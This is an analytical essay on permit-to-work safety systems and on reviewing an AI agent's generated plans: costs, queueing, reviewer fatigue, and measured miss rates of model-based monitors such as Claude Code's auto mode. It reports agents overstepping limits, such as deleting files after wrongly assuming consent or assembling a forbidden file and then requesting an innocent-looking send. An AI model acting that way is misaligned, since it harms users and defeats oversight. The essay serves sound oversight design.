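HSE's report *Dangerous Maintenance* found that 30% of all reported incidents in the chemical industry were related to maintenance, and that permit systems were implicated in over 20% of those. Riley and Weyman (1995) cite these figures in *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* as background to their research for HSE. Together, the figures mean that permit systems were implicated in at least 6% of all reported incidents. A 1998 notice about HSE's leaflet *Permit-to-work systems* says that a third of accidents in the industry were maintenance-related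 and that the largest single cause was a lack of adequate permit systems.

These figures don't show how many accidents permits prevented, and "implicated" could cover a missing permit, a bad one or a good one that the crew ignored. Comparing accident rates for similar jobs with and without permits would be more informative, but it would be hard to do fairly because plants use permits for their most dangerous work.

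The findings on permit quality are worse. In a study of small and medium-sized factories, which Wilkins Safety reprints, two-thirds of the permits did not adequately identify potential hazards, and two-thirds of the companies were not checking their systems adequately. The study probably dates from the 1990s, when Riley and Weyman were surveying small and medium-sized chemical plants, so today's figures could be quite different. Most of the jobs presumably ended without an accident. But if two-thirds of permits miss hazards, many plants are approving jobs without much analysis.

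Barrett and Scott saw this at some larger sites too. Staff seemed to tick boxes instead of thinking about the hazards, and at some sites the only precaution on every permit was the special instruction to "work safely". In one case, staff issued a standard permit for welding in a cramped space below floor level without recognising that the space was a confined area. In another, a crew handed back a pump with its drain valve open. When operators filled the pump, flammable liquid escaped where people were working.

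More than twenty years after Piper Alpha, staff at some of the 90 sites also filed suspended permits together with completed ones, and cross-references between permits were far from universal. Barrett and Scott usually had time to look at only one or two jobs per site, and they give no counts for most of these faults. Their review is good evidence that the faults persisted at professionally run sites, but not of how common they were. In 2018, Scott and Bunn judged that most systems generally worked as designed, although many had shortcomings, often missing signatures at hand-back.

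Audits don't necessarily reveal problems with permits. One company proudly told Barrett and Scott's team how many audits it had done, but seemed unconcerned that a high proportion of the permits were defective. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that many performance indicators only measure whether people have filled in the form properly. A form for pump A on Piper Alpha could have been fully signed without mentioning the valve.

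### When permits arrive together

A site visit takes time, and permit requests tend to arrive at the start of the day shift. At one large facility, the requests overwhelmed the control panel operator and completely distracted them from running the equipment, according to a 2018 CCPS case record that H2tools (2025) reproduces. The company appointed separate permit approvers. HSE also recommends spreading the work over the day or adding approvers at busy times.

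The case record gives no daily total, but even a modest number of requests can overload one issuer. Suppose 40 requests arrive at seven in the morning and each needs a 15-minute visit. A single issuer would need ten hours to sign them all, while crews waited. The issuer could save most of that time by signing them in the control room and copying the risk assessment from a similar job.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Field Review of Permits* (2021) asks companies whether their staff do either of these things, and whether they limit how many permits one person may issue, but it gives no figures on how often they do. It describes an accident in which workers removed a blind from a water pipe at a cooling tower while a crew was doing hot work at the neighbouring tower. A fire and explosion killed 22 people. The crew's permit did not take account of the work next door. A copied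 assessment is likely to miss such dangers, because the neighbouring job differs each time.

### Which jobs get a permit?

Plants analyse only some jobs this way. HSE considers ordinary instructions or procedures adequate for most work and reserves permits for jobs that need extra care, such as welding, entering vessels, and cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances. Replacing pump 17's seal would need a permit because the crew has to isolate and open equipment, but reading the pump's pressure gauge would not.

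Intermediate arrangements also exist. Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work (PTW) procedure* (2026), from an Australian power company, provides for pre-approved permits and master permits with subsidiary permits under them. Some of the sites in Barrett and Scott's review required a job safety analysis only for unusual or especially hazardous work and relied on standard procedures for the rest.

Cost is one reason for this rationing, but more permits can also make a plant less safe. OGP reports from experience that applying the procedure to all activities may weaken it, and the IChemE Safety Centre warns that unnecessary permits devalue the system. An issuer who has signed 50 permits for changing light bulbs may give only a quick glance to the next one, even if it is for a pump with a shared relief valve. Long lists of standard advice have a similar effect within a single form. HSE asks designers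 to balance routine reminders about gloves and tidiness against the dangers specific to the job.

Someone has to decide in advance which jobs are dangerous enough to need a permit. OGP suggests that companies assess the risks of their activities and list the types of work that need permits. The company then uses this design-time analysis to decide which jobs to analyse individually, and a mistake in the list can mean that nobody looks closely at a dangerous job. For example, running a diesel engine near flammable vapour can cause a spark, but Barrett and Scott found that often no permit type clearly covered such work. Some sites had added a new category for work that might cause sparks.

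### Electronic permits and drafted analyses

Software could have shown Piper Alpha's operators both permits at once, but only if its data linked the valve to pump A. The valve and the pump were in different places and had separate permits, so a search for "pump A" might not have found the valve. A team can enter such links from the drawings in advance.

Barrett and Scott were surprised in 2012 by how few companies had computerised their permits, even at new sites. They expected software to help with planning and finding permits, but to make it harder to control how many copies were in circulation. The IChemE Safety Centre was still writing for users of paper permits in 2021. HSE advises companies to assess the risks of changing from paper to software, and to train people in the permit process as well as in using the software.

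A language model could also draft the job safety analysis. This would save the issuer time, but it might make the old problem worse, because a fluent generic draft is harder to recognise as generic than a row of ticks. Researchers could test this by giving the model jobs with a known local danger, such as work on a neighbouring cooling tower, and counting how often the drafts mention it. They should also count how often issuers still visit the site when they already have a draft that looks finished.

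### From permits to generated plans

Evidence from process plants supports examining individual jobs that remove safeguards, even after a thorough design study. It does not support examining every job in equal depth, which plants deliberately avoid. For the pump agent, this suggests a detailed review of plans that open equipment or disable protection, and a quick check of the rest against approved templates.

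In some ways, an automated gate should do better than the people on Piper Alpha. It doesn't leave a permit on a desk or miss a signature at the end of a shift, and it can keep a pump from starting until the valve job is closed. Many of the failures in the surveys happened because people were tired or hurried, so they may be weak evidence about software.

However, people can visit the pump and notice things that aren't in any record. Like the fire service, OGP relies on workers to notice when circumstances change, and requires them to stop and consult the supervisor. An agent that deletes files or sends emails by itself may have nobody to notice a change and stop the work.

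The agent also has far more plans to check against each other. If each of its 2,000 daily plans took five hours to carry out, more than 400 would be in progress at any moment, making over 80,000 pairs that might interfere. No shift handover could cover them all. Software could compare them quickly, provided each plan lists everything it affects.

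## What each approach costs when plans come by the thousand

If each of the pump agent's 2,000 daily plans got a 15-minute site visit, as a permit does, the visits would take 500 hours a day. How closely an owner can check each plan depends on a few quantities, most of which are easy to estimate.

### A simple cost model

- F is the cost of the first design-time study.
- R is the cost of redoing it after a change, and k is the number of times that happens.
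- N is the number of plans the agent writes.
- q is the cost of a quick check on one plan, such as a comparison with the design team's rules.
- d is the cost of a deep review of one plan, meaning a full per-plan analysis.
- x is the share of plans that the quick check sends to deep review.

The total costs are then:

design-time analysis alone: F + kR

per-plan analysis alone: N × d

layered approach: F + kR + N × (q + x × d)

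These totals cover only the work of analysis. They leave out the harm from dangerous plans that pass and the losses from delaying safe ones.

Suppose six people study the pump agent for 15 days of six hours each. F is then 540 person-hours, which is within the range that DOE's estimates for a HAZOP imply. Suppose a deep review takes 1.5 person-hours, for example two people for 45 minutes. This is quick, since a team would need about three hours to discuss all 49 deviations in pump 17's plan. Even at that pace, reviewing every plan would take as many person-hours as the study after 540 / 1.5 = 360 plans, which the agent writes in less than four and a half hours. Reviewing all 2,000 plans would take 3,000 person-hours a day, or 375 people working eight hours each. Giving them weekends off would raise the number of people needed to more than 500.

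Redoing the study hardly affects this result. A team that repeated the study every week would spend about 28,000 person-hours a year, against 1.1 million for reviewing every plan. But an agent that writes five plans a week would take 72 weeks to reach the break-even point of 360 plans. If its tools changed every quarter, its owner would spend 540 person-hours per quarter on studies to avoid about 98 person-hours of review. A study saves labour only if the agent writes more than F / d plans before somebody has to redo it.

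### Most of the work comes from false alarms

The design-time study alone takes little work partly because nobody then reviews the plans, so a fairer comparison adds a quick check of each plan. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the pump agent writes two dangerous plans a day. Suppose the check catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the safe plans. It then stops about 42 plans a day, of which about two are dangerous. Deep review of those 42 takes 63 person-hours, which requires eight people instead of the 375 needed to review every plan. The check misses one dangerous plan about every ten days, or about 36 a year.

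Halving the rate of false alarms would nearly halve the number of reviewers needed. Catching 99% of dangerous plans instead of 95% would add only one review every 12 or 13 days if false alarms stayed the same, but a stricter check usually stops more safe plans too.

The figure of 36 also depends on the reviewers recognising every dangerous plan they receive. Only one in 22 of the plans they review is dangerous. If they approve a tenth of the dangerous ones, another 69 pass each year, nearly twice as many as the check misses.

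Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured rates for a check used in practice. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model judges its riskier actions before they run. The model first acts as a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning at length. This second review removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions.

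Auto mode did worse in a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, who gave it requests that varied in specificity and risk. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports the results for 253 actions. The table applies all these rates to the pump agent.

| Check | Misses | False alarms | Plans stopped per day | Person-hours of deep review per day | Dangerous plans passed per year |
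|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented check | 5% | 2% | 42 | 63 | 36 |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 172 | 258 | 48 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 10 | 14 | 124 |
| Auto mode, HKUST and ETH test | 81% | 19.8% | 396 | 594 | 591 |

A check on shell commands may do better or worse on maintenance plans. Anthropic's miss rates also come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate behind the 17% figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, the last two columns vary so widely that an owner who hasn't measured the check can't say what the layered approach will cost.

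According to the table, using only the fast filter would take 243 more person-hours a day than using both stages and would stop 76 more dangerous plans a year, which is nearly 1,200 person-hours for each additional plan stopped. That time is probably worth spending if the typical dangerous plan could burst a pump casing, but not if it would only delay a repair until the afternoon.

### Why plans wait for a reviewer who isn't always busy

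Suppose one person checks all 2,000 plans, taking 40 seconds each on average. A plan arrives every 43.2 seconds, so the reviewer is busy 93% of the time and has a little to spare. In the standard model of a single queue, the average delay from a plan's arrival to the decision is

W = S / (1 − S / A) = 40 / (1 − 40 / 43.2) = 540 seconds

where S is the average review time and A is the average time between arrivals. Each plan therefore takes nine minutes, of which more than eight are waiting. Several plans sometimes arrive close together, or one takes unusually long, and a queue forms. The reviewer can't prevent this by working ahead in the quiet moments, because the next plan doesn't exist yet.

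In the model, plans arrive at random and independently, at the same average rate day and night. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer takes plans in order and works without breaks. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the average delay would fall to just under five minutes. If the plans also arrived exactly 43.2 seconds apart, none would have to wait. Real arrivals could easily be more bunched than random ones and cause longer delays, as they do at plants where every crew wants its permit at seven in the morning.

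When the reviewer is close to full capacity, a small increase in review time makes the delay much longer. If the average review takes 42 seconds instead of 40, the delay rises to 25 minutes. At 44 seconds, the reviewer falls further behind every day.

A second reviewer who takes plans from the same queue cuts the average delay from nine minutes to 51 seconds. More reviewers can bring it closer to 40 seconds, but not below that. The same arithmetic applies to the 42 plans a day that go to deep review. If each takes one person 1.5 hours and three reviewers are on duty around the clock, a plan waits an average of three hours before review starts. With a fourth reviewer, the average wait is 23 minutes. An owner who hires just enough reviewers to do the work will therefore have long delays.

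### People who approve all day

A reviewer may not notice much in forty seconds. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an AI agent. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, often in a way that was visible only from earlier steps. In one example, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor, a request that looks harmless.

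Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the forbidden actions. A second group, who saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps, took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. A third group, who saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action, took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%, but the difference in approvals between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

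In the queueing model, a median review time of 16.3 seconds corresponds to an average of about 24 seconds, because a few reviews take much longer than the rest. One reviewer working at that speed could handle the pump agent's plans with an average delay of under a minute, but would approve more than half of the dangerous ones, so a short queue may mean that nobody is reading the plans. A median of 38.6 seconds corresponds to an average of about 56 seconds, so one reviewer who read the log could never keep up.

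Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if people working on their own projects did four times as well, they would still miss nearly half of the commands.

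In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They seem to give a plan more attention than a single command, which is encouraging for per-plan analysis. However, they may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they notice dangers. They also see far fewer plans than prompts, and if an owner sent them hundreds of plans a day, they might approve those by habit too.

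Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar changes over seven months in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The median time before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests longer queues rather than closer reading. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality, but they think the fall in comments points more towards habit.

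Sending more plans to human reviewers can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reaches 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when software sent the reviewer all 125 actions, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. In the pump example, eight people share 42 deep reviews a day, or about five each, so they can give each plan far more attention than someone approving 2,000 could.

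Rules don't save much attention if the people who write them keep postponing the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people use such rules.

In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who judged every action. Recruitment wasn't fully random, but the result suggests a risk for design teams that write "ask a person" wherever they can't agree.

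An owner also should not turn past approvals into new rules. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Some users stop reviewing. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking.

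### What a model reviewer costs

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text of about four characters. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Suppose that in a quick check of a plan, a small model reads 3,000 tokens, containing the plan and the relevant rules, and writes 100. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its small model GPT-6 Luna. One check then costs $0.00035, and 2,000 checks a day cost $0.70.

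For a deep review, suppose a much stronger model reads 150,000 tokens of drawings, logs and other plans, and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and findings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reading costs $1.20 and writing costs $0.80, for a total of $2. If 125,000 of the input tokens are the same for every plan, Anthropic's discount for reusing stored text lowers the total to about $1.03. A reviewer that consults many records one after another would use more tokens and cost more. But at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, 1.5 person-hours cost $90, so the model would be cheaper even if it used ten times as many tokens.

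With the invented check's error rates, the first year's costs for the pump agent are roughly these:

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| People review every plan in depth | $65.7 million |
| A model reviews every plan in depth | $1.46 million |
| Design study and quick check; people review the stopped plans | $1.41 million |
| Design study and quick check; a model reviews the stopped plans | $63,000 |

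No owner would pay people to review every plan in depth, but having a model do it now costs about as much as having people review only the 42 stopped plans. The choice between the two therefore depends on which catches more dangerous plans. Using a model also reduces the cost of stopping one more dangerous plan by using only the fast filter, from about $70,000 (nearly 1,200 person-hours) with human reviewers to about $1,600, provided the model identifies the plan as dangerous.

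The study costs $32,400 at the same wage, so the total cost of a model's deep reviews passes it after 16,200 plans instead of 360. The pump agent writes 16,200 plans in about eight days. An agent that writes five plans a week would take 62 years, so its owner would need another reason for a study, such as the chance to fit a second relief valve. Models could also make the study cheaper, for instance by drafting the 280 rows of the HAZOP for the team to correct.

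Deep review by a model takes minutes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens a second, so 20,000 tokens take just over six minutes. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 takes 108 seconds to produce its first token. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates if the customer agrees to wait up to eight hours for an answer.

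If each review takes six minutes, about nine of the pump agent's reviews would be running at any moment. The provider can run them in parallel, so no plan has to queue unless the owner reaches a usage limit. Six minutes is too long only for urgent plans, such as one to shut down an overheating reactor. Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where an agent's files came from without calling a language model. It took a median of 24 milliseconds per check.

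OpenAI already combines limits set in advance with a model reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives typical figures for the company's coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. A second model reviews the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asks the user about the other three. Without the second model, the user would have received 720 requests. Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the sandbox, which uses almost no resources per action once designed.

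### What an owner should measure

The easiest quantity to measure is the number of plans the agent writes between changes that would force a new study. If that number is well below F / d, reviewing each plan costs less. If it is far above, the owner should do the study and then measure how many safe plans the quick check stops, because these false alarms account for most of the remaining cost. Running the check on a few thousand past plans that caused no trouble would give a good estimate. Averages don't show the morning rush, so the owner should also record when plans arrive, how long reviews take and how long each kind of plan can safely wait.

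Miss rates are harder to measure because dangerous plans are rare, but owners can plant some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals with serious errors and blocking the actions so that a mistaken approval does no harm. With 200 planted plans, an owner could measure a catch rate of 95% to within about three percentage points. Planting some at the end of a shift would show whether tired reviewers still notice them. For the time between tests, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask have probably stopped reviewing the plans.

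Planted plans contain only dangers that somebody has thought of. To find the others, the owner has to review in depth a random sample of the plans that passed the check. In the pump example, about one passed plan in 20,000 is dangerous, so the owner would need nearly 60,000 reviews for a 95% chance of including at least one. Those reviews would take people about 88,000 hours. A model could do them for about $117,000, but it would find the dangerous plan only if it could detect what the check had missed.

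## How deep is an analysis made in seconds?

A model can review pump 17's plan in about six minutes for $2, while a team of engineers would need about three hours to discuss its 49 deviations. The saving is worthwhile only if the model finds roughly what the team would.

### Measuring depth

Suppose a team spends a day on one plan and lists 20 real hazards. A model lists 50 findings for the same plan. Twelve match the team's, six are real hazards the team missed, and the other 32 are wrong or trivial, such as a reminder to wear gloves. The model's recall, the share of the team's hazards it found, is 12 / 20 = 60%. Of its findings, 18 / 50 = 36% are valid. A researcher who treated the team's list as complete would count the six new hazards as mistakes and report 12 / 50 = 24%.

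Both figures give an obvious hazard the same weight as an obscure one, so researchers also need to measure the depth of the analysis. They can count the links in each causal chain. "Removing the valve may cause excess pressure" has one link. The reviewer of pump 17's plan followed a longer chain, in which the valve comes off, pump 18 loses the protection it had through the hose, a blockage raises the pressure and the casing bursts. Researchers can also count the interactions an analysis considers. The reviewer found the conflict over the hose only by comparing rows of the table, and forty-nine deviations form 1,176 pairs that could conflict.

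A few seconds leave little time for either. At about 53 tokens a second, Claude Opus 5 can write some eight words about each deviation in ten seconds, which is enough to write "no effect" but not to describe a chain of events. In six minutes it can write about 300 words on each, not far below the 500 or so that a team might speak in three or four minutes. An owner could also run 49 copies at once, one for each deviation, and finish in about eight seconds. But the copy studying the spray wouldn't have the results of the copy studying pump 18's protection, so something would still have to compare the copies' results.

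### Models compared with engineers

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried STPA with ChatGPT on emergency braking and on a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that using ChatGPT without human intervention might be inadequate because it was unreliable. Later models produce worksheets that look much more like an expert's.

A HAZOP worksheet written by a language model can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and instructions, then compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets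 share a lot of standard vocabulary, which may explain how a model can match the wording and still get the causes wrong. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which some 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The models also mostly suggested procedures as safeguards, so a design team that relied on them might never consider changes to the equipment, such as fitting a second relief valve.

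*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more recent comparison. It uses 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers made under ISO 26262. All concern the same fault, in which a car's motor delivers unrequested power, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. Two engineers reviewed each case, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another model graded the written answers against the engineers', and its grades on a sample of 180 closely followed those of human experts.

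The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the particular situation would lead to the dangerous event. They often left out details of the scenario that mattered. This is the clearest evidence that models can list plausible dangers without working out how a situation would lead to them.

They also rated risks badly. The best model assigned the correct ASIL in 53% of cases. On a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, the best score was 0.261 out of 1. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. Of the cases that the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models rated 14.9% as needing only ordinary quality management without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. Written reasoning usually improved their estimates of how long the fault could last before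 it became dangerous. Some of the models already reason before answering, so the test measures the effect of asking for a written explanation, not of more thinking time.

Interactions seem to be difficult too. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work on their own through STPA and a second method, which looks at how ordinary variations in different activities combine. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. By contrast, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy when models complete STPA tasks within real analyses that people had built. The results are compatible, because filling a gap in a structure that an engineer has drawn is much easier than deciding what belongs in it.

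Researchers have also begun to apply models to individual jobs. *HARNESS* (2025) demonstrates a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that takes an expert's high-risk work plan and returns a list of risks and weaknesses for the expert to check. The system analyzes each plan and leaves a person in charge, but a demonstration can't show how many hazards the system misses. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which includes 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, found models far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

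None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so their figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Judging commands and plans before execution

A reviewer also has to turn its findings into a decision. The robot safety gate by Obi and colleagues divides the work between a language model and fixed rules. The model looks for hazards in the task, then in the surroundings, then in what is known about the user. At each level it considers four kinds of hazard: physical harm, psychological harm, the robot exceeding its abilities, and dangers that remain after the action. This gives the model 12 cells to fill, like a small HAZOP table.

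Software then checks each hazard against a library of templates, which contain conditions for preventing it. The software uses rules to reject any command that involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. If important information is missing, or a hazard matches no template, it refers the command to the user. The robot can therefore still stop for a hazard that the library's writers overlooked, if the model identifies it.

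The researchers compared five methods on commands that experts had labelled. A method that asked for clarification counts here as having blocked the command.

| Method | Unsafe commands accepted, out of 100 | Safe commands blocked, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| The gate, using GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP, a constraint-based planner | 26 | 12 |
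| RoboGuard, a rule-based safeguard | 39 | 21 |

The same model caused far fewer false alarms inside the gate than alone, which suggests that a good structure can improve an analysis without a faster or stronger model. But 46 of the test commands were ambiguous, and the right response to those was to ask for clarification. GPT-4o alone did so for 42 of them and the gate for only 13, so some of the gate's apparent precision comes from making decisions it should have left to the user. The researchers also created the hazard library themselves. In a separate simulation, the gate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but the simulation included no safe tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

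These figures are for commands, which the gate checks before a plan exists. A later stage checks the resulting plan against the templates' conditions. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports planning times for a simulated robot crew, which give an indication of the delay such a gate can add. Planning took an average of 3.0 seconds in the full system with an enforced safety gate, and 1.4 seconds with a language model alone. The gate caught the problem in all eight missions that contained a fault, but with so few missions, its true catch rate could be as low as 68%.

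An automatic review can also make a plan worse. In tests for *VerifyLLM* (2025), small language models wrote robot plans that lacked 10 or 11 necessary actions on average and had 14 to 18 ordering mistakes. One automatic method for correcting the plans raised the number of ordering mistakes to nearly 23.

A model can recognise a danger and still respond badly to it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *ResponsibleRobotBench*, had GPT-4o mini plan for a simulated robot that was cutting something near a person. The model identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never asked for help, although it had that option, and every run ended in an unsafe state. Similarly, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in Claude Code's auto mode, the model had recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

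That helps explain why auto mode did so much worse in the test described on besthub.dev. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the check had to determine exactly which ones the user had allowed. Similarly, a reviewer of pump 17's plan could mention the shared relief valve and still approve the job because the work order requires a valve test. Researchers should score the verdict as well as the list of hazards.

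### STPA applied to the analysis tool

A tool that writes hazard analyses can itself cause harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues treat such a tool as the system to be analysed. Its controllers include the language model, the automatic validators, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. From the unsafe actions of these controllers, the researchers derive 21 principles for what the tool writes:

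| Purpose | Principles |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Go through every control action; consider interactions between components; apply all four types of unsafe action |
| Accuracy | State confidence and evidence; invent no terms or standards; claim no regulatory approval |
| Usefulness | Make each constraint measurable; suggest how to verify it; name who is responsible |
| Honesty about limits | Call the analysis incomplete; list its assumptions and gaps; never present it as authoritative |
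| Consistency | Keep one format; answer rephrased questions alike; disclose settings that affect repeatability |
| Confidentiality | Keep sessions separate; leave out unnecessary sensitive details |
| Work with people | Ask the engineer to review each part; invite challenges; ask about unclear descriptions; confirm the scope before widening it |

Eight more principles cover the machinery around the model:

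- log every call to the model;
- record each run's inputs and settings;
- record the exact model version;
- store digital fingerprints of the text by default, not the text itself;
- record which set of principles was in force;
- compare different models' findings by meaning, not wording;
- hold back the final report until the automatic checks have run;
- treat the system description as data, never as instructions.

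The tool's software also controls the structure of the analysis. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model can still fill a slot with something worthless. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. Some of those entries may be padding, since two of the twelve cells in the STPA table for the pumps didn't apply.

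The researchers tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. The 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The other eight made no measurable difference here, as expected, since they mostly concern record-keeping.

Another test checked whether the tool could rediscover its own principles by analysing itself. According to a keyword search, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. However, this weaker pair covered six of the eight when its instructions contained no principles. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the keyword count doesn't measure how strong a set of principles is. They also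 report that they could not reproduce an earlier, more favourable result.

On three ordinary systems, including a medical infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions and GPT-4o listed 45. No safety engineers have independently scored these analyses, so nobody knows how many of the additional 138 are real. The evaluation shows that the tool can produce more careful and traceable documents, but it provides little evidence about whether they contain the hazards an expert team would find.

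### When two reviewers make the same mistake

An owner might try to make up for shallow reviews by adding a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same plans. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both are wrong as

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and the chance is simply the product of the two rates.

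Suppose both reviewers examine every plan the pump agent writes, and either can stop a plan. One misses 5% of dangerous plans and the other misses 10%. The agent writes 730 dangerous plans a year.

| Correlation | Dangerous plans both miss | Number per year | Share of the better reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 8 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 16 | 57% |
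| 0.39 | 3.0% | 22 | 39% |
| 0.69, the maximum here | 5% | 36 | 0% |

Measured correlations are high enough to matter. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are worth only

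9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also share mistakes, but less than these models do.

Choosing reviewers from different companies has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read judgements from the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A reviewer from a different family may make more mistakes, which can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation. Stronger models won't necessarily make more independent errors, either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate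 models had more highly correlated errors. A better reviewer would still miss fewer unsafe plans, but a second one like it would catch a smaller share of those the first missed.

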